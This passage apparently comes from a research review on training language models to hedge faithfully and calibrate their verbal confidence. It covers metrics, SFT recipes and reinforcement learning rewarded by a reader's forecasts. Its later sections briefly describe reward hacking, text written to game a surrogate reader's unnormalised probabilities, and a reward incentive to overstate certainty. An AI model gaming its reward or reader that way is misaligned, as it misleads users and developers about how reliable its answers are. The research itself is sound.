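Liu and colleagues also conclude that methods for calibrating confidence to truth can harm faithfulness. Two such methods cut cMFG from between 0.51 and 0.62 to between 0.10 and 0.29. One gives more weight to the relevant words when estimating uncertainty, and the other has the model list facts and reflect before stating its confidence. Empty bins may explain part of the drop, because cMFG can't fall below 0.2 if all ten bins contain answers with one claim each. This limit exists because a claim with a confidence of 0.5 can't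 have a gap larger than 0.5. A third method, temperature scaling, raised cMFG in 8 of 16 comparisons and lowered it in 5, so the evidence for a general conflict between calibration to truth and faithfulness is weak.

In May 2026, Yona and colleagues put current leading models at 0.5 to 0.7, about the same range as in the studies of 2024 and 2025. They don't name the models.

### Whether "likely" keeps its meaning

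These scores depend on what hedges mean to people. A model could score badly and still use hedges consistently in its own way. If it always used "perhaps" when its confidence was 0.8, someone who read its answers often could learn what it meant. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether models do this, using 13 models and 11 datasets. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since surpassed.

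For each model and task, the study averaged the model's intrinsic confidence across all sentences with the same hedge, treating the absence of a hedge as another hedge. It then used these averages to predict the model's confidence in new sentences. Across models, the average error ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same task and from 0.12 to 0.29 on other tasks. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a reader who had learned what its hedges meant on one task would be off by an average of about a quarter of the scale on another.

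Gemini 3.1 Pro looks much steadier, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges also vary little in confidence. Within a task, the standard deviation of their confidence levels was only 8% of the mean, compared with 16% for GPT-5 and 29% for Llama 3.1 8B. Such similar levels are easy to predict and give readers little information.

Even if the confidence that each hedge signals changes between tasks, the order of the hedges might stay the same, so that "likely" always signals more confidence than "perhaps". For 11 of the 13 models, the rankings on different tasks had an average correlation of at least 0.68, but much of this came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. Without the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it was still 0.78 for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. A reader can therefore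 learn something from whether most of these models hedge, but much less from which hedge they use.

Part of the drift in what a hedge means follows the difficulty of the task. In most of the models, the same hedge, such as "likely", went with higher confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate, with correlations of up to 0.70.

When Liu and Cohan repeated the test on four models with a MetaFaith-style prompt, the hedges became harder to tell apart. The spread of their levels fell from 22% to 15% of the mean for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 29% to 13% for Llama 3.1 8B. This fits the suspicion that such prompts raise cMFG partly by making models hedge more uniformly.

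### A direction that controls hedging

The weak link between wording and consistency also shows up inside the models. As a model processes a question, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, took the questions that a model answered with the most doubtful wording and those it answered with the most confident wording. For each layer, they averaged the points in each group and subtracted one average from the other to get a single direction in the space.

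Ji and colleagues then pushed the model's internal state along this direction while it was answering. Pushing one way made the answers more doubtful, and pushing the other way made them more confident. This worked in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, though Qwen2.5 responded less than the others. A direction found with one set of trivia questions also worked on two other sets. They conclude that a single linear feature governs verbal uncertainty. Their experiment supports the slightly weaker claim that this direction is enough to change how sure a model sounds, since other features could have the same effect.

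Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies between samples. Its correlation with verbal uncertainty averaged between 0.28 and 0.34 in the three small models and 0.60 in Llama 3.1 70B. Some of the mismatch is an artefact of refusals, because a model that replies "I don't know" every time sounds very unsure but has low semantic entropy. On PopQA, where Llama 3.1 8B refused 43% of the questions, its correlation was only 0.05.

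A control for hedging that is partly independent of consistency can also be used to make hedging match consistency. Ji and colleagues pushed a model towards expressing doubt whenever its answers varied more than its wording suggested. In Llama 3.1 8B, confident wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3% of all responses, while correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%. About two-thirds of the drop in confident errors came from new refusals, and the other third came from wrong answers that were now hedged. On one of the three datasets, a push in a random direction achieved most of the same reduction, but on the other two the hedging direction was at least twice as effective. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning and training on metacognitive feedback have the same goal but change the model's weights.

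### Guessing and refusing

A model that lacks a fact can also decline to answer, and there are measurements of this for the newest models. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that has 6,000 questions on 42 topics and penalises guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a newer version with 3,000 questions, which scores accuracy separately from the "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get right. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and refuses 30, its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%.

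The table shows results from late 2026, all published by Artificial Analysis. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from its November post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, and those for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort come from its October post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*. The other two come from its results page. "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

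| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess, and the setting seems to affect this too. A model that refuses every question has a guessing rate of 0%, so a low rate does not always indicate self-knowledge.

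Refusing to answer also discards correct answers, all of which a model could keep by hedging the doubtful ones instead. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that is wrong on 25% of questions and has well-calibrated confidence with an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce wrong answers to 5% of all questions by refusing those it is least certain about, the model has to give up 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still gives up about 28%. They took these AUROC values from studies published in 2024 and 2025, so the newest models may lose less.

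The hallucination rate can't show whether a model hedges its guesses, because the formula has no term for how sure an answer sounds. If GPT-6.2 Astra labeled every guess as a guess and Gemini 4 Argon stated all of its answers flatly, their rates could still be the same.

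## Experiments with supervised fine-tuning on hedged text

Instructions to hedge have had limited success, so several groups have instead used supervised fine-tuning on hedged text. People's hedges reflect their own knowledge rather than a particular model's knowledge, so developers have to make new examples for each model and decide how confident it should sound about every claim. Some experiments base that confidence on how often the model repeats a claim, and others on how often its claims turn out to be right.

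### Summary distillation

Band and colleagues used the first approach in the first stage of their training. Summary distillation, as they call it, turns a model's disagreements with itself into hedges, in four steps:

1. A language model turns a trivia question into an open request. Instead of asking for the title of the classic book in which a boy hides in an apple barrel on a ship, the request is for a paragraph about that book.
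2. Llama 2 7B writes eight different paragraphs in response. It had not yet learned to follow requests, so its prompt also includes eight example paragraphs, which GPT-4 wrote and Band and colleagues checked against Wikipedia.
3. Claude 2, a stronger model from Anthropic, merges the eight paragraphs into one and hedges each claim according to how many of them made it.
4. Llama 2 7B learns by SFT to write the merged paragraph directly from the request. The training set had 10,000 such pairs.

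Suppose that six of the eight paragraphs name *Treasure Island*. With invented counts for the other claims, the hedges might be:

| Claim | Paragraphs that make it | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| The book is *Treasure Island* | 6 of 8 | "a 75% chance" |
| The book is *Kidnapped* | 1 of 8 | "could also be" |
| The book is *Robinson Crusoe* | 1 of 8 | "could also be" |
| The boy overhears a plot | 5 of 8 | "probably" |
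| The story is set at sea | 8 of 8 | "certain" |

The merged paragraph would then read something like this:

> I estimate a 75% chance that the book is *Treasure Island*, though it could be *Kidnapped* or *Robinson Crusoe*. The boy probably overhears a plot while hiding. I am certain the story is set at sea.

Summary distillation does not use the correct answer, *Treasure Island*, to create the training example. If six paragraphs had named *Kidnapped*, the example would give *Kidnapped* a 75% chance. The method therefore teaches a model to report its intrinsic confidence, which is calibrated only if the model's claims are true about as often as it repeats them.

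Eight paragraphs also give only a rough measure of consistency. If the model names *Treasure Island* 75% of the time in the long run, exactly six of the eight paragraphs will name it only 31% of the time, and the standard error of the observed percentage is about 15 points. Individual hedges in the training set are therefore noisy, although much of the noise should average out over 10,000 examples.

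To test the result, Band and colleagues had a prompted language model read each paragraph and forecast the answer to the original trivia question. The table shows the reader ECE for four sources of text, all based on Llama 2 7B. All training questions came from TriviaQA. Jeopardy contains similar trivia, SciQ has science exam questions, and BioASQ has biomedical questions written by experts.

| Source of the text | TriviaQA | Jeopardy | SciQ | BioASQ |
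|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on unhedged paragraphs | 0.388 | 0.379 | 0.449 | 0.625 |
| Eight summaries as examples in the prompt, no training | 0.257 | 0.254 | 0.324 | 0.476 |
| SFT on summaries | 0.166 | 0.162 | 0.313 | 0.389 |
| The summaries themselves | 0.112 | 0.104 | 0.295 | 0.374 |

The first row is the natural comparison for the third because it comes from SFT on the same requests, with one ordinary paragraph for each. Its ECE equals its error rate. On TriviaQA, the reader's top answer was right 61.2% of the time and the ECE was 0.388, so the reader must have put nearly all of the probability on whatever the text stated. SFT on summaries cut the ECE by more than half, with almost the same accuracy (61.0%).

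### What imitation loses

The last row shows how well calibrated the merged paragraphs are before any model is trained to imitate them. It is not a practical system, since every new question would require eight paragraphs and a call to Claude 2. On TriviaQA, the SFT model has an ECE of 0.166, compared with 0.112 for the merged paragraphs. SFT kept about 80% of the merged paragraphs' improvement over unhedged text.

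Bad hedging may not account for all of that loss. Merging eight paragraphs works like a vote, and the summaries' top answer was right 63.7% of the time, 2.7 points more often than the trained model's. If both texts were overconfident and expressed the same confidence, this difference alone would add 0.027 to the trained model's ECE, half of the gap. The other half would then come from bad hedging. The trained model has no samples to count, so it has to predict from the request alone how much they would disagree.

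The gap shrinks to 0.018 on SciQ and 0.015 on BioASQ because the summaries themselves are badly calibrated on these questions, with ECEs of 0.295 and 0.374, not because the imitation is any better. On BioASQ, Llama 2 7B's paragraphs agreed with each other much more often than they were right, so most of the error is already in the frequencies and better imitation would hardly help.

The second row of the table shows how much hedged examples help without fine-tuning. Putting eight hedged summaries in Llama 2 7B's prompt gave an ECE of 0.257 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.381 for unhedged examples. With the same kind of prompt, GPT-4's ECE fell by a similar proportion, from 0.192 to 0.119. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on 10,000 summaries lowered its ECE much further on TriviaQA. On SciQ, fine-tuning was barely better than the eight examples (0.313 against 0.324, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals),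 but on BioASQ it was clearly better.

Band and colleagues also had the models write biographies of 500 people, a task that was not in the training, and scored each claim separately. ECE was 0.301 after SFT on summaries and 0.619 after SFT on unhedged text, and the share of correct claims rose from 38% with unhedged text to 44% with summaries. They attribute the higher accuracy to the hedged models' tendency to make less precise claims, which are easier to get right. The later reinforcement learning stage improved both calibration and accuracy on all of these tests.

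### Other hedges based on consistency

Summary distillation changes a model's answers as well as its hedges, because the majority answer in the samples becomes the main answer in the summary. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) introduces Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which aims to change only the hedges. It keeps every sampled answer and adds a hedge to each.

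Eikema and colleagues took 5,654 questions from PopQA and sampled ten short answers to each from the model they wanted to train. A small language model compared each answer with the other nine, and the answer's confidence was the share of those nine that didn't contradict it. The researchers then used a fixed table to convert this confidence into one of nine phrases, from "impossible" (up to 0.1) through "possible" (0.4 to 0.55) to "certain" (above 0.9). They based the table on a meta-analysis of how people interpret such phrases. In one version, a 12-billion-parameter model from Mistral rewrote the answer to include the phrase. In the other, a template added a sentence such as "It is likely" at the end.

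The method would turn the eight samples about the apple barrel into eight training examples instead of one. Each of the six answers that name *Treasure Island* agrees with five of the other seven, which gives a confidence of 0.71, or "quite likely". The two answers that name *Kidnapped* and *Robinson Crusoe* agree with none of the others, so they get "impossible". A model that learns these examples perfectly still names *Treasure Island* in six out of eight answers.

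Eikema and colleagues trained three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The table gives their faithfulness on PopQA, measured by cMFG:

| Model | No hedging instruction | Instruction to hedge | Trained, hedge in the sentence | Trained, hedge at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

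With the hedge in the sentence, OLMo 2 13B's hedges followed its confidence to a considerable extent. Its score of 0.78 is not enough to show this on its own, because a model that hedged every claim at 50% would score 0.75. But OLMo 2 13B varied its hedges. It used "impossible" in 34% of its answers, "almost impossible" in 20%, "somewhat doubtful" in 16%, "very likely" in 8% and "certain" in 2%. If it had spread the same mix of phrases over its answers at random, it would have scored only about 0.63, taking each phrase at the middle of its range.

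The training left the model's answers largely unchanged. OLMo 2 13B's accuracy on three sets of questions fell by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points. Eikema and colleagues also sampled 20 answers per question before and after training, grouped them by meaning, and compared how often each answer came up. These frequencies differed only slightly more than they did between two batches from the model before training. When the hedge came at the end of the answer, training changed the frequencies less than adding an instruction to hedge did.

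The wording is the weak point. More than half of the trained model's answers on PopQA name somebody and then call the answer impossible or almost impossible, as in "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us". A person would take that sentence to rule Michell out, but it only means that the model gives his name in few of its samples. "Possibly Roger Michell, but this is a guess" would be a more natural way to say 10% or 15%. The phrases seem easy to change, since a version with a different list, from "highly improbable" to "definite", scored 0.80.

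Fixed lists of phrases limit most of this work, because models and people hedge in many more than nine ways. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected a much wider range of hedges. They generated 40,000 sentences by having GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer 200 questions from SimpleQA at five levels of confidence, from certainty to a refusal. Five paid online workers then rated how confident each sentence in a random sample of 10,000 sounded, from 0 to 100.

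Some workers gave 100 to sentences that declined to answer, although the instructions said to give 0. Tao and colleagues therefore identified the workers who followed this instruction, computed their average rating for each of the five levels, and discarded all ratings more than one standard deviation from that average. This removed about three quarters of the 50,000 ratings. The benchmark consists of the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings. The filter no doubt removed many careless ratings, but it must also have removed real disagreement about what the hedges mean. Tao and colleagues say that both 30% and 70% would be reasonable ratings for "I believe the answer is apple".

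They trained a mapper, a small model that reads a sentence and outputs a confidence score, on the human ratings of sentences that did not make it into the benchmark. Its typical error (root mean squared error) on the benchmark was about 7 points out of 100. GPT-5 was off by about 14 points when asked directly for a score, and by about 17 points with the prompt that Yona and colleagues had used to measure decisiveness. The mapper had an advantage in this comparison because its training ratings had gone through the same filter as the benchmark. It also scores a whole test set in about a second, while GPT-5 takes ten minutes.

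Tao and colleagues then used the generated sentences for supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. For each of the 200 questions, they sampled ten answers from the model, measured how much their meanings varied, and assigned the question to one of the five levels. They paired each question with 40 sentences at its level, which made 8,000 training pairs.

This recipe has two weaknesses. First, the 8,000 pairs contain only 200 different judgements of confidence, whereas summary distillation has at least one for each of its 10,000 requests. Second, the prompt for writing the sentences included the correct answer, so each sentence states an answer that Qwen3-8B may never have given, with a hedge that reflects how much the model's answers varied. If all ten of the model's samples named the same wrong person, the training example would name the right one with high confidence.

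Training improved results modestly on other questions from SimpleQA. After the mapper converted the wording into numbers, the ECE was 0.755, down from 0.778 before training. AUROC, the chance that a right answer sounds more confident than a wrong one, rose from 0.48 to 0.58. Instructing the untrained model to hedge worked better on both measures (ECE 0.715, AUROC 0.66). Among larger models, the same instruction lowered Claude Sonnet 4's ECE on SimpleQA from 0.54 to 0.20 but left GPT-5's at 0.47.

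### Hedges based on correct answers

A model can give the same wrong answer every time, so checking its consistency misses errors that an answer key would catch. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, combined the model's estimates of whether its own answers were correct with a correction based on an answer key. They used two sizes of Google's Gemini 1.0 and questions from TriviaQA and AmbigQA, another set of factual questions.

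The model answered each question four times. Chaudhry and colleagues then prompted it to judge whether each answer was true or false, and calculated the raw confidence by dividing the probability of "true" by the combined probability of "true" and "false". They corrected this number with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to examples with known outcomes. For instance, if answers with a raw confidence of 90% are right 75% of the time, the correction replaces 90% with 75%. Fitting the function required 2,000 questions with known answers for TriviaQA and 1,000 for AmbigQA. To make the training examples, they converted the corrected numbers into phrases, using a table based on a survey of how people interpret probability words, and added the phrases to the answers.

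The fine-tuned models' hedges were reportedly well calibrated on held-out questions from the same two datasets, for both model sizes, with and without earlier training to follow instructions. The test converts the phrases back into numbers with the same table that produced them, so it shows calibration only for a reader who gives each phrase the same number as the table.

Chaudhry and colleagues also compared hedges placed before, within and after the answer. Those placed after it were the best calibrated. This makes sense because a language model generates text from left to right, so a hedge that comes first is generated before the answer it describes. In Eikema and colleagues' Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, by contrast, hedges at the end did worse than hedges within the sentence. Chaudhry and colleagues measured how well hedges matched the truth, while Eikema and colleagues measured how well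 they matched the consistency of the model's answers. The studies also used different models and phrasings, so there is no general rule yet about where a hedge should go.

In all the recipes so far, somebody has to work out the right hedge for each example before training starts. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, found a way around this for the special case in which the hedge is a single number after the answer. The model answers a question and then writes "Confidence:" followed by a whole number from 0 to 100. Just before it writes the number, it assigns a probability qᵢ to each of the 101 options. ConfTuner uses all of these probabilities at once. With y = 1 for a correct answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, training minimises

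loss = Σᵢ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

This is the model's expected Brier score when it samples a number from its probabilities. Suppose answers of a certain kind are right 60% of the time. If the model puts all the probability on "60", the average loss is 0.24. If it puts half on "30" and half on "90", the average loss is 0.33. Li and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when all the probability is on the number closest to the true chance of being right. Because the formula covers every possible number, the method trains directly on a proper scoring rule, without the random trial and error of reinforcement learning. It would not work for a paragraph, where nobody can list all the possible hedges.

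Li and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. On new questions from the same set, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.480 to 0.041 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.677 to 0.103 for Ministral 8B. For Qwen2.5 7B it fell only from 0.631 to 0.421, so the method can leave a model badly overconfident even on the kind of question the model was trained on.

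The most recent of these experiments concerns reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three small reasoning models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics problems. The models' stated confidence was concentrated at a few high values, even for wrong answers. Reinforcement learning can only grade confidence values that a model produces, so Wang and colleagues designed a round of SFT, called CalibSFT, to make the model use the whole scale before reinforcement learning.

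They sampled 50 responses to each problem, kept the reasoning and the answer, and replaced the stated confidence with a new target:

target = ½ × (share of the 50 responses that are correct) + ½ × (1 if this response is correct, 0 if not)

If 30 of the 50 responses are correct, the correct ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The first half of the formula reflects how hard the problem is for the model, and the second half separates right from wrong answers to the same problem. The average target is still 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, the success rate. Wang and colleagues prove that the average target always equals the success rate and that the best confidence for a problem under any strictly proper scoring rule therefore stays the same.

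The model solved many problems every time or never, and 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, so the formula alone would not have spread the confidence out. Wang and colleagues therefore drew an equal number of responses for each target value. This technically breaks the guarantee about the average, but they checked that calibration remained comparable. To keep the model from learning bad mathematics from the wrong responses, they trained on the stated confidence in every response but on the reasoning only in correct ones.

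On eight sets of mathematics problems, this training lowered the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.344 to 0.142 and raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.80. Accuracy hardly changed (59.3% before and 58.5% after).

### What each recipe needs

| Recipe | Basis for the hedge | Answer key | Other models that help make the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary distillation | Agreement among 8 samples | No | Claude 2 |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | Agreement among 10 samples | No | A small contradiction detector, and Mistral 12B in one version |
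| Tao and colleagues | Agreement among 10 samples | Yes, to write the sentences | Four commercial models |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | The model's rating of its own answer, corrected | Yes, for 1,000 to 2,000 questions per dataset | None, unless the hedge goes within the answer |
| ConfTuner | None, the loss grades every number | Yes, for every question | None |
| CalibSFT | Success rate over 50 samples and correctness | Yes, for every question | None |

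Faithful Uncertainty Tuning with the hedge at the end comes closest to using only the model's own samples. As Eikema and colleagues acknowledge, a model trained this way is still confidently wrong wherever its samples agree on a mistake. They defend relying on samples by treating accuracy as a separate goal for the rest of the model's training. They did not measure calibration to the truth, so their results don't show how far a reader could rely on the hedges.

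An answer key removes this problem where one exists, and Chaudhry and colleagues' recipe shows that the key can be small. In principle, Band and colleagues could have used one or two thousand biomedical questions to correct the frequencies in their summaries in the same way, which would have addressed the main error on BioASQ. But keys exist mainly for questions with short answers that a program or a person can check. For a clinical note or a biography, a developer would need to have each claim checked. Summary distillation is the only recipe in the table that puts several hedges into one text, and it can do so because counting agreement doesn't require checking the claims.

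A stronger model is more a convenience than a necessity. Claude 2 compared eight paragraphs claim by claim, which Llama 2 7B could hardly have done in 2023. Today's small open models might be able to, though none of these experiments tested that.

### Style or knowledge

SFT might teach a model how to hedge without teaching it when. The model could imitate the training examples fairly well by learning to use phrases like "I estimate a 75% chance", without learning which answers have that chance of being right. It might still look fairly well calibrated on questions like those in training, because the average confidence expressed in the examples matches its average accuracy on such questions. Unfamiliar questions are a harder test, because its average accuracy on them may be different.

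ECE is not enough for this test, because it can improve through style alone. Imagine a model that is right 45% of the time and always claims 95% confidence, for an ECE of 0.50. If training makes it claim 70% every time, the ECE falls to 0.25, but readers still can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. AUROC would reveal this, because it stays at 0.5 throughout. The table shows both measures on data that differ from the training data:

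| Training | Unfamiliar test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues, SimpleQA | NQ-Open | 0.440 | 0.284 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| ConfTuner on Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | Average of four sets | 0.226 | 0.125 | | Higher |
| ConfTuner on Ministral 8B, HotpotQA | Average of four sets | 0.380 | 0.210 | | Higher |
| ConfTuner on Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | Average of four sets | 0.315 | 0.254 | | Higher |
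| CalibSFT, mathematics | Average of eight sets of other tasks | 0.469 | 0.255 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The first row is good evidence against the pure style theory. NQ-Open consists of real questions that people typed into Google. Before training, Qwen3-8B's wording was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Afterwards, the AUROC was 0.73, slightly higher than the 0.725 of a method that samples many answers and measures how much they vary. A model that had learned only to add hedges would have stayed near 0.5. Some of the gain may come from refusals, which Tao and colleagues count as a confidence of zero, but a model also needs some self-knowledge to refuse the right questions. The gain on NQ-Open was much larger than on SimpleQA, the source of the training questions. SimpleQA is harder, and GPT-5 mini gets about 20% of its questions right, compared with nearly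 60% for NQ-Open.

ConfTuner's gains also transferred, but they were smaller on unfamiliar datasets. It cut Llama 3.1 8B's ECE by more than 90% on HotpotQA and by 45% on the four unfamiliar sets. Among those four, ECE fell from 0.190 to 0.039 on trivia questions, but only from 0.147 to 0.139 on StrategyQA, whose questions require several unstated reasoning steps. Li and colleagues report that training raised AUROC for all three models. They also asked the trained models to express confidence as "high", "medium" or "low", although the training had used only numbers. These words separated right from wrong answers better than the untrained models' words did, which suggests that the models had learned something about their own answers and not just a habit of writing certain numbers.

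Faithful Uncertainty Tuning kept nearly all of its gains on other factual questions. OLMo 2 13B scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two sets it had not trained on, compared with 0.78 on PopQA. Eikema and colleagues note that these sets differ from PopQA in style and difficulty but are not strictly outside its domain, and all three contain short factual questions. Scores this close to 0.75 are also weaker evidence without the mix of hedges that made the PopQA result convincing.

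CalibSFT is the clearest case of the failure that critics of SFT worry about. After training on mathematics, Qwen3-8B answered other kinds of question, most of them factual. Its ECE almost halved, but its AUROC fell, so its confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell from about 92% to about 72%, as in the imaginary example above. The Brier score supports this reading, because although it improved from 0.45 to 0.29, a model with the same 46% accuracy that wrote "46%" after every answer would have scored 0.25. On the mathematics problems, CalibSFT scored 0.17, well below the 0.24 of such a constant guess. GPT-3 had shown a similar pattern in 2022, when training on addition and subtraction left it no better than a constant guess on multiplication and division.

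These results are compatible if self-knowledge transfers between similar tasks but not between very different ones. Tao and colleagues and Eikema and colleagues trained models on one kind of factual question and tested them on another, whereas Wang and colleagues trained on mathematics and tested on facts. In mathematics, a model can look for signs of error in its working, such as a step that doesn't follow or two methods that disagree, but it has no such signs when it half-remembers a birthplace. ConfTuner was tested in the opposite direction, with training on factual questions and testing on school mathematics. There the ECE of two models fell by roughly 30%, while that of Qwen2.5 7B didn't change. Distance between tasks is only a plausible explanation, because there are so few experiments and they also differ in how they set the target confidence.

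Chaudhry and colleagues left out TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often mislead people. Gemini's ratings of its own answers were poorly calibrated on this dataset, and even correcting them with known answers didn't make them good enough to build training examples from. SFT can teach a model to express its confidence in words, but on questions like these that confidence may be a poor guide to whether its answers are right.

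Wang and colleagues attribute the drop in AUROC to the limited generalisation of supervised training. When they continued training with reinforcement learning, four of the five methods they tried raised AUROC on the unfamiliar tasks above its original level.

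## Experiments that reward text by the reader's prediction

In supervised fine-tuning on ready-made hedges, the model also learns their mistakes. Reinforcement learning can instead reward a text for what a reader concludes from it. Band and colleagues did this in their second training stage, decision-based reinforcement learning, which starts from the Llama 2 7B model that had already learned to hedge from summaries.

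In each round, the model writes a paragraph for an open request, such as the one about the boy in the apple barrel, and a reader forecasts the answer to the trivia question behind the request. The reward is the log score of this forecast, which depends on the probability the reader gave to the correct answer (*Treasure Island* in this example).

### The surrogate reader

Training ran for 1,500 steps of 512 paragraphs, which adds up to 768,000 forecasts. Asking people or a large commercial model for that many would be slow and expensive. Band and colleagues therefore trained a surrogate reader, which imitates the forecasts of their simulated reader, a prompted version of Claude. It has two parts:

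- The extractor reads the question and the paragraph and lists every answer the paragraph offers, such as "Treasure Island; Kidnapped". It is a fine-tuned version of RedPajama 3B, a small open model.
- The forecaster reads the question, the paragraph and one answer from the list, and gives that answer a probability. It is a copy of the SFT model with further training.

Any answer not on the list gets a probability of zero. The list is needed because no network can output a separate probability for every possible string of words. To train both parts, Band and colleagues had the SFT model write paragraphs for 20,000 trivia questions and collected Claude's forecasts, telling Claude to ignore anything it already knew about the answer. They argue that reading is easy to imitate, because a reader who sees "a 75% chance" only has to copy the number.

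The forecaster rates one answer at a time, so its probabilities may not add up to 1. A model could exploit this by writing text that gets a high probability for several incompatible answers at once. The reward therefore includes a penalty on the sum:

reward = ln f(correct answer) − 5 × |1 − Σ f(answer)| + 5 − 0.1 × ln(probability of the text now / probability under the SFT model)

Here f is the surrogate's probability, and the log score treats any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001. Band and colleagues prove that the reward stays strictly proper if the factor on the sum penalty is above 1, and they use 5. The added constant, also 5, doesn't change which text gets the highest reward, but they found that it reduced reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward in ways its developers didn't intend. The last term penalises drift from the SFT model. For example, a text 1,000 times more probable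 than under the SFT model has its reward reduced by 0.1 × ln 1,000 = 0.69.

### Why the reward teaches a model to list alternatives

Suppose that, on questions of a certain kind, the model's first answer is right 75% of the time and its second answer is right the other 25%. The table gives the reward for three ways of writing this, leaving out the constant and the drift penalty:

| Text | If the first answer is right | If it is wrong | Average |
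|---|---|---|---|
| "The book is *Treasure Island*" | 0 | −9.21 | −2.30 |
| "A 75% chance that it is *Treasure Island*" | −0.29 − 1.25 = −1.54 | −9.21 − 1.25 = −10.46 | −3.77 |
| "A 75% chance that it is *Treasure Island*, and 25% that it is *Kidnapped*" | −0.29 | −1.39 | −0.56 |

The honest hedge without an alternative gets a lower average reward than the flat claim. It leaves 25% of the probability unassigned, which adds a sum penalty of 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, and when *Treasure Island* is wrong, the true answer still gets only the minimum probability of 0.0001. Even without the sum penalty, this hedge would average −2.52. Under the Brier score for a single claim, it would beat the flat claim (0.19 against 0.25, where lower is better).

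Naming the alternative changes the result because it reduces the penalty for a wrong first answer from 9.21 to 1.39 when the alternative is right. With the same 75/25 split, the alternative is worth naming if it is right in more than about one in nine of the cases where the first answer is wrong.

The trained model does list alternatives. In its paragraph about the apple barrel, it gives *Treasure Island* a 75% chance, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%, *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* 5% and some other book 5%. For a biomedical question about which GTPases (a class of enzymes) a certain process requires, it gives 70% and 20% to two wrong answers and 10% to the right one. The forecast is poor, but its log score is −2.3 instead of −9.2. For a doctor who needs to know about the less likely condition, listing alternatives is probably the most useful thing the model learns from the reward.

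By the same arithmetic, a model that can't name any plausible alternative gets the highest reward by claiming certainty, even when it is right only 75% of the time. The proof that the reward is proper doesn't rule this out, because it assumes no minimum of 0.0001 and forecasts that can put probability on every possible answer, while a paragraph can name only a few. The incentive to overstate confidence should therefore be strongest on subjects the model knows least about.

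### Results with the simulated reader

Band and colleagues trained on 40,000 TriviaQA questions and tested with Claude as the reader:

| Questions | ECE after SFT | ECE after RL | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.166 | 0.108 | 61.0% | 64.7% |
| Jeopardy | 0.162 | 0.088 | 62.5% | 65.7% |
| SciQ | 0.313 | 0.213 | 54.9% | 56.9% |
| BioASQ | 0.389 | 0.342 | 38.5% | 38.9% |

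Reinforcement learning cut reader ECE by about a third on TriviaQA and SciQ and by almost half on Jeopardy, without reducing accuracy. As a control, Band and colleagues trained a model on unhedged text with a reward for correctness alone. Its accuracy on TriviaQA was 63.3%, slightly lower than the hedging model's, and its ECE was 0.367.

On the science questions, the model also became better calibrated than the summaries it had imitated during SFT (0.213 against 0.295 on SciQ). The hedges in those summaries reflect only the model's consistency, whereas the log score uses the correct answers, so the model can learn from it that consistency overstates the chance of being right. Some of what the model learned from trivia evidently carried over to science exams.

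Much less of the improvement carried over to BioASQ, where ECE fell by only 12%. An ECE of 0.342 means that the reader's top probability is off by 34 percentage points on average. If this is all overconfidence, which is likely, the reader gives her top answers an average probability of about 73%, but they are right 39% of the time. A reader who answers only when she is at least 70% sure would therefore answer many questions that she should skip.

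### Gaming the surrogate reader

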